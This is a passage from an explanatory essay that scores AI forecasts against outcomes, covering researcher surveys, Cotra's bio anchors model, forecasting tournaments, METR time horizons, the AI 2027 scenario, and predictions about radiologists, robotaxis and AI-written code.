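| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
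| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2022 panel predicted that some tasks were years away when AI had already done them. For example, a program had beaten leading poker players in 2019. The panel also expected five tasks that were still open to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey ended, completed all five. Respondents may have misread the questions about tasks already done because they assumed a survey wouldn't ask about them, but that wouldn't explain their error on the other five. The panel also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the real one.

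Alexander suggests that researchers pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. If a task sounds six years away, they say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If it happens in 2023, the 2016 group looks much better at forecasting than the 2022 group, though both reasoned the same way. In the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

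The contrast between the panels is probably less sharp than Alexander makes it. He counts two tasks, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from a video, as achieved when he scores the 2016 panel but not when he scores the 2022 panel. Without them, the 2016 panel's dates would have been too late for four tasks and too early for at least six. He also points out that none of the 2022 forecasts came true on time or late, but none could have, because the earliest date on the list was 2024 and he was writing in 2023.

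The 2022 panel still did badly. Nine of its 32 tasks had been achieved by 2023, and the respondents had given eight of those less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so early. A well-calibrated panel should see about three of 32 tasks arrive that early in all, and this one had seen eight within a year.

### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts ran the third survey in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the fourteen months since the second survey, which may help explain why the dates for HLMI and full automation moved so much closer.

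Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the even-chance date for HLMI was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in the second, 2047 in the third and 2042 in the fourth. The expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 18 in eight years, with most of the drop coming after 2022. The date for full automation was 2098, still 56 years later than the date for HLMI.

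Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve choices. Because individual researchers disagree widely, the combined curve can cross 50 per cent in a year that hardly anyone named, so 2042 should not be read as the year a typical researcher expects HLMI.

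The sample is also limited. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the six venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since their employers now publish less. If they expect faster progress than academics do, including more of them would give an earlier date, but it would also add more people with a financial interest in the answer.

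The survey's 2024 wave also asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year before. The exact figures deserve little trust, because such an event has no base rate and the respondents' forecast dates vary by half a century with the wording of the question. They do show that the worry is common outside the AI companies, though it is not necessarily most researchers' main worry. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their chief concern.

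### Cotra's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report in which she tried to calculate a date for transformative AI instead of asking people for one. Four years earlier, her colleague Muehlhauser had given very little weight to calculations like Moravec's, because estimates of how much computation the brain does differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he spoke to expected software to be the main obstacle. But he also cited a large review of past technology forecasts, by Carie Mullins, which suggested that extending measured trends usually works better than asking experts. His own 70 per cent range for the wait until HLMI was 10 to 120 years.

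Cotra took both of his objections into account. She used a wide range of estimates for the brain and treated better software as one more trend. The model has four parts:

1. **Computation needed.** How many arithmetic operations would it take to *train* a transformative system with the methods of 2020? Cotra based her guesses on biology. One started from the computation a human brain does, and another, at the extreme, from all the computation in all animals' nervous systems during evolution. She then took a weighted average.
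2. **Price.** How fast does the cost of an operation fall?
3. **Spending.** How fast does the largest sum that anyone will pay for a training run grow?
4. **Algorithmic efficiency.** How fast do better methods reduce the number of operations needed for the same result?

Spending divided by the price of computation gives the amount of computation someone can afford. That amount grows each year, while better algorithms reduce the amount needed for transformative AI. In the model, transformative AI becomes affordable when the two amounts meet, and the chance that this will have happened reaches 50 per cent in 2052.

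A simplified version shows how much each part matters. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's central requirements were about a trillion (10¹²) times higher. If affordable computation grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*, closing the gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*c* × *a*) years. The table keeps *c* at 3.6, the rate later measured by the research group Epoch AI, and changes only *a*.

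| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Combined yearly growth | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7 times | 17.9 | 2038 |
| 1.7 times (the study she started from) | 6.1 times | 15.3 | 2035 |
| 3 times (Epoch AI's later estimate) | 10.8 times | 11.6 | 2032 |

Changing one growth rate moves the date by six years. If computation only doubled every year, the same change would move it by more than thirteen, from 2049 to 2035. Cotra's own date was later than any in the table because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast and gave some weight to much larger requirements. An error in the requirement matters less, since making it ten times larger adds only a year and a half to the top row. Critics who concentrated on the strange evolutionary estimate were therefore mostly attacking a part of the model that hardly affected the date.

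### The post-mortem

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) finds that Cotra was roughly right about spending and price. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation researchers needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance on ImageNet. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, so the amount had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on transformative AI. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Improvement was faster on the hardest tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by then.

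In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected computation and algorithms combined to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that the actual growth was 10.7-fold. But he also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in computation alone, so one of the two 3.6 figures may be a mistake.

A more basic limitation of the post-mortem is that Alexander can't compare Cotra's date with the real one, because nobody has built transformative AI. He compares it with what forecasters think now, and if they are wrong, 2052 could still turn out to be a good forecast. There is much better evidence that she got a growth rate wrong than that she got the date wrong. She was probably overconfident either way, because her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters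 now think most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using single values for quantities as uncertain as algorithmic progress.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that the growth rate was the real cause. The commenter argued that social pressure had more or less settled what a respectable date would be, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if she had used a higher rate. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change largely to thinking and talking, not to events in the world, yet her date moved in the same direction as the general mood.

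Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose, since hardly any research on algorithmic progress existed and even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low. The table partly supports him, because using the unadjusted figure removes less than half of the six-year difference. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 changes showed there had been other ways to reach an earlier date. That is true of almost any model with several uncertain parts, which makes the accusation hard to refute. Checking the growth rates is more useful, and anyone can do it.

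### Reluctance to follow a steep trend

Metaculus forecasters had the same trouble with fast growth. Alexander reports that their estimate for the arrival of "weakly general AI" began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared. It then rose by about fifteen years for no obvious reason, and dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google described PaLM, a language model. PaLM used much the same method as GPT-3 with more computing power, and it improved about as much as earlier measurements had suggested.

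One forecaster explained that the results were predictable but still removed uncertainty. That is reasonable up to a point, since trends do stop, but someone who thinks a trend will probably continue shouldn't move a forecast by many years when it does. The size of the drop suggests that many forecasters had seen the trend but had not really believed it.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a cleaner test in 2021, when he commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best program then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent in June 2022 and about 52 per cent in June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

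The score in June 2022 was 50.3 per cent. Google achieved it by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text, having it write out its working, and taking the most common of many answers. The forecasters had predicted roughly that score for 2025, three years later, and it was well outside their 90 per cent range for 2022.

Google published the result in the last two days of June and listed the previous published best as 6.9 per cent. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Scores on MATH had barely risen, and the benchmark's creators had reported that larger models did little better on it. To expect 50 per cent, a forecaster would have had to ignore that record and rely on the much steeper improvement of language models in general.

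The forecasts for Steinhardt's other three benchmarks missed in both directions. Programs did much better than forecast on a broad test of academic knowledge and slightly better at recognising actions in video. On the third, which tests whether an image classifier can resist deliberate attempts to fool it, the forecasters expected about 70 per cent and the best program reached about 67.

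## Forecasts of AI capability since 2022, scored against results

Steinhardt asked his forecasters about only four benchmarks. Since 2022 other organisers have asked larger groups a wider range of questions, and many of the deadlines have passed. Most of these forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at tests. Their errors about revenue, public opinion and AI's usefulness in research were less consistent.

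### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists began forecasting threats to humanity, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other participants more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute says participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

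The table shows how probable the two groups had thought the actual results on four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

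On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent gives a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the experts' 8.6 per cent gives (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. A 50 per cent forecast would have scored 0.25. One question can't show that either group is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen. The other three results point the same way, but they add less evidence than three independent results would, because the same improvements in language models raised AI performance on all four questions.

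Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

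Like Tetlock's experts, most individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. When a rare event doesn't happen, the no-change rule scores a perfect 0, while a careful forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01. People also adjust trends for their own reasons, and unless those reasons are good, the adjustments add error. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts removed much of this error. The median was slightly better than the no-change rule but no better than extending the trend. Neither rule is always reliable, however, and assuming no change would have been wrong for all four results in the table.

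The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two, probably for several reasons. The groups differed so little in accuracy that much of the ranking may be luck, and only some of the 38 questions concerned AI. A forecast of extinction by 2100 also depends on matters that no benchmark tests, such as whether people could keep control of a very capable system. Two participants who both expected an Olympiad gold in 2025 could disagree completely about whether people would keep control. The results therefore don't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried about long-term risk. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

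Metaculus forecasters had already made similar mistakes. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the site, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023), the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

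### A survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the next year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The respondents were an unusual group, since AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

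Respondents could also give a range they were 80 per cent sure would contain the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
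| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

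The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2022, but the near-perfect figure for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so two rows have two starting values. The median FrontierMath forecast was well below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and somewhat above it among those who answered afterwards. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, and others expected AI companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

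The largest error was about revenue, which was nearly double the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December the three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. These respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, and they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. But they overestimated how much the public would worry, so not all of their forecasts were too low.

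The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent put the chance of a rise at 60 per cent for hacking, 65 per cent for acting without human control, and 30 per cent for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 per cent each time. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give someone with only basic training much help with such weapons. OpenAI abolished a fourth rating, for persuasion, before the year ended. OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so the scores partly measure how well respondents predicted the company's judgement.

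### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks become less useful for measuring progress as AI systems approach full marks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure intended to stay useful for longer. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI systems attempt the same tasks. Systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each system's success rate, and the system's 50 per cent time horizon is the human task time at which that curve falls to 50 per cent.

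A horizon of four hours means that the system completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. It doesn't mean that the system works for four hours, or that it could do half of someone's job. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter because the system has to be more reliable.

Forecasters like the measure because it has grown at a fairly steady rate, but using it to predict a date also requires assuming a threshold and a doubling time. Suppose AI could take over programming once its 80 per cent horizon reached a working year, or 2,000 hours. The best systems passed three hours in April 2026, and getting from three hours to 2,000 takes 9.4 doublings. AI would reach the threshold in about May 2029 if each doubling took four months, or in the summer of 2030 if each took five and a half. With a threshold of three working years, the 2029 date would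 be six months later.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project had used time horizons as their main evidence, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they admit that it is unclear what horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will double faster and faster, and that this can change the forecast date enormously.

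METR can also no longer measure the best systems reliably. In May 2026 it warned that its current tasks gave unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. This is a bigger problem than ordinary measurement error. When METR corrected its method in March 2026, some recent values fell by up to 20 per cent, but if horizons double every four months, an error of that size moves a predicted date by little more than a month.

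### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming at a leading company early in 2027, speed up its research, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was the single most likely year for Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder and a former OpenAI researcher, but that his median was already 2028. Other members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as what "an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", but many readers took 2027 as the team's prediction.

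The team wrote the scenario with many dated figures so that people could check it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measured progress during 2025 went at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions would have given 75 per cent, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category. The individual results varied widely:

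- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, when the scenario had 85 per cent.
- Time horizons grew 4 per cent faster than in a central run of the team's 2025 model. They grew at only two-thirds of the speed shown on the graph that the team had originally published, which contained an error.

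The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65 per cent mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. A more relevant measure is uplift, or how much AI speeds up the companies' own research on AI software. The team estimates that uplift was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted for that point, and attributes the shortfall mainly to having overestimated uplift at the start. One of the graders replied to the blog that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. That is fair evidence that customers find the systems useful, but it doesn't show that the systems speed up research.

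In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70 and 90 per cent. By then it had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the SWE-bench forecast, which was badly wrong, and those about computing power in late 2025, so the two grades don't cover quite the same predictions. The failures it listed included the predictions that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and that AI companies would have better security than they did. The worst numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the survey respondents had also done.

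Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier over the same period. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that he had changed his mind and now thought autonomous programming likely in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. His own median for autonomous programming was late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved that median to mid-2028, after switching to METR's newer data and estimating a shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

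By August his median was November 2027. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance to a date after October 2070. They wrote that they were still very uncertain, although they had got similar dates from three methods.

On 10 November 2026 the team revised its forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that the team attributes to AI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points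 out that METR called the 80 per cent figure a guess and left some of the supporting evidence out of the public version.

Even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by November. The team then selected the few simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, whose median was February 2027. If METR is right, the model had just forecast poorly, so its February date deserves little weight. The simpler extrapolations in the same post, which mostly run from July 2027 to mid-2028, don't have this problem, but several depend on Anthropic's own reports about its staff and research.

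A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had asked how much the team's dates would swing with each new piece of data. The dates changed three times in one year, which suggests they swing a good deal. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but anyone planning around one of these dates should expect it to change again before long.

### The expert panel and Metaculus

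Many other experts give much later dates. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly panel of more than 300 specialists in computing, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, its median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Under the panel's strict definition, AGI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

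The institute initially misreported one of the panel's first results. The question asked what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the "rapid" progress scenario as the closest match to reality. In that scenario, AI does years of research in days and outperforms any human programmer. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent, which the institute announced as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expected share of a vote does not give the probability of an outcome. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that she will win. The institute corrected its wording after readers noticed the mistake. Even a true probability that the scenario would be the closest match would not have been the chance that everything in it would happen, because the closest match could still be a poor one.

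Metaculus forecasts had also moved later. In late July 2026, they were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the site's stricter question. A forecast can move later even if nobody becomes more pessimistic, because each month without the event rules out the earliest possible dates. The "weakly general AI" question also resolves only when one system has passed all of its tests, which companies may see little reason to arrange. AI could therefore gain the abilities the question is meant to track before it resolves, even if the forecast resolution date is accurate.

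### Todd's claim that almost everyone was too slow

Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. In Todd's account, experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was, and those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, who overestimated it slightly.

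Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sits on the institute's panel. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath and 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. By the end of 2025 it had scored 40 per cent on FrontierMath and 53 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, and by September 2026 its FrontierMath score had reached 94 per cent. Most of the panel had forecast lower scores than Todd on both tests. Most panellists also expected an 80 per cent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, which AI systems reached in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by December, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

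Mathematics produced the largest surprise. AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution. Todd himself had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of doing this by December 2027.

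He gives two explanations for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also expected benchmark scores to rise by equal steps. Early on, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent may represent as much progress as a later one from 10 to 20, so a steep trend can be easy to miss while scores are low.

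These examples support Todd's claim about tests and revenue fairly well, but there are reasons to discount the rest. He chose the examples and graded some of his own informal statements as "on track" or "too slow". He also had a stake in the result, because critics had accused his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of repeating company hype, and he now concludes that it was too cautious. He discloses this and reports his failures, including a revenue forecast that may prove too high. Some of the misses also have the same cause, which is that the faster trend continued. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems, so forecasts from 2025 and scores from September 2026 may not refer to quite the same test.

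Todd's view of the company leaders depends on generous marking. He writes that things they promised within six months took between six and 18, but taking three times as long as promised means the forecast was more than a little too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally of the most prominent public predictions, marks predictions that come true late as wrong. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold had come true. The four failures included Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five famous statements are an even poorer sample than Todd's, because people remember bold claims best. The two tallies are still compatible, because panels of forecasters can underestimate test scores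 while executives overestimate how soon AI will do something much harder to test.

### From test scores to dates

A surprising benchmark score should change estimates of when transformative AI will arrive only if people who expect it early and people who expect it late had predicted different scores, and often they had not. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal. If both expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a score of 40 per cent has a likelihood ratio of 1 and supports neither forecast over the other.

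The results of the AI Digest survey fit this. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others but were no more accurate. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

High scores do count against late AGI forecasts based on slow progress on tests. In 2025 fewer than a quarter of the panel's experts expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. An expert who forecast AGI in 2050 because they thought such problems would hold AI back for years now needs another reason. One possible reason is that tests differ from real work. RE-Bench, for example, was designed to measure AI's ability to do AI research, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real researchers work with millions of lines of code and often learn only much later whether an idea was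 good.

One way to narrow the gap is to forecast practical tasks. In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI an 80 per cent chance of doing each of five tasks that year and a 20 per cent chance of doing each of five harder ones, which implies that AI should do about five of the ten by the end of December. By 13 August, AI had clearly done two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. The blog judged that AI had probably done two more, and that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected.

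Even so, the blogger did not automatically raise their estimate of the chance of the most extreme outcomes. The ten tasks had to be easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and progress on them was uneven. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but the blogger couldn't find a clear case of an AI system organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought a wedding for a hundred guests was still far beyond them.

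## Forecasts of AI's effects on work and daily life, 2016 to 2026

A program that settles open questions in mathematics but can't organise a birthday party will change most people's lives less than its test scores suggest. OpenAI made a similar point in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), writing that when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, "not much about the world changed". The commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right, and that this makes it more puzzling that the predicted growth and job losses haven't appeared.

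Four well-known forecasts concerned what AI would do in ordinary workplaces and on the roads.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | AI reads some scans very well, and hospitals employ more radiologists |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | Tesla has over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | It had none |
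| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Anthropic's own share was "over 80 per cent" in May 2026 |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Little visible change outside software |

### Radiologists

Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years", a qualification that many retellings leave out.

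Even by the longer deadline, radiologists are doing well. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the average radiologist's salary in 2025 at $571,000. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 per cent over thirty years, but this is also a long-range forecast, and it comes from the profession itself.

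The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton made his prediction, separates it from his advice. The prediction was about reading images, and Knowable Magazine calls it prescient because AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance. A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that deep learning can't do what a radiologist does. The two articles may be describing different things, since a program can find a tumour on a scan without being able to do the rest of the job. The Decoder reports that Hinton has since admitted that he looked too narrowly at image analysis and overestimated the speed of change. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

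One Mayo radiologist helped to develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Whether such tools eliminate jobs depends on the demand for scans. If they saved a department a fifth of its working time, it could read the same number of scans with a fifth fewer radiologists, or 25 per cent more scans with the same staff. No jobs would be lost if doctors ordered that many more scans.

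Hinton's advice did some harm. The New Republic's writer knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, giving up well-paid work that hospitals still needed. *The John Henry Generation*, an article on the radiology website AuntMinnie, nevertheless argues that AI will take over reading scans in stages, first as a second reader, then alone at night and in emergency departments, and only later for complex MRI scans. If that is right, Hinton was early by a decade or two, and a student choosing a forty-year career might still want to consider his warning.

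### Self-driving cars

Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis, or driverless cars for hire, on the road the following year. Tesla did not open a robotaxi service until June 2025, with a small number of cars in Austin, Texas, each with an employee on board to monitor it.

The technology was closer than this suggests. In October 2020 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began offering the public driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix. But a car that can drive itself around one carefully mapped, mostly dry suburb is still far from one that people can use everywhere.

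Driving also requires extreme reliability. A car that makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles will get through almost any demonstration without one, but a million such cars each driving 100 miles a day would make 10,000 serious mistakes every day. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a book on the AI industry, calls this kind of difficulty a last-mile problem and notes that autonomous vehicles still need some human intervention.

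### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made his forecast in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. According to CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" and added that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". He did not specify whose code he meant. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether it was secure, though he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually. He was therefore not predicting that programmers would be out of work in 2025.

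In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google has put its share at 75 per cent. If "more than 80" means less than 90, even Amodei's own company missed his deadline for 90 per cent by at least eight months, and it also missed his later deadline for "essentially all". Both companies sell AI that writes code, so the share elsewhere is probably lower. Still, Amodei was closer to the truth about Anthropic than anyone who dismissed his forecast as absurd in March 2025.

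In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is respectable for a trend he had followed since 2019, but it is several times longer than the three to six months in his forecast, so he shouldn't have given such a precise date.

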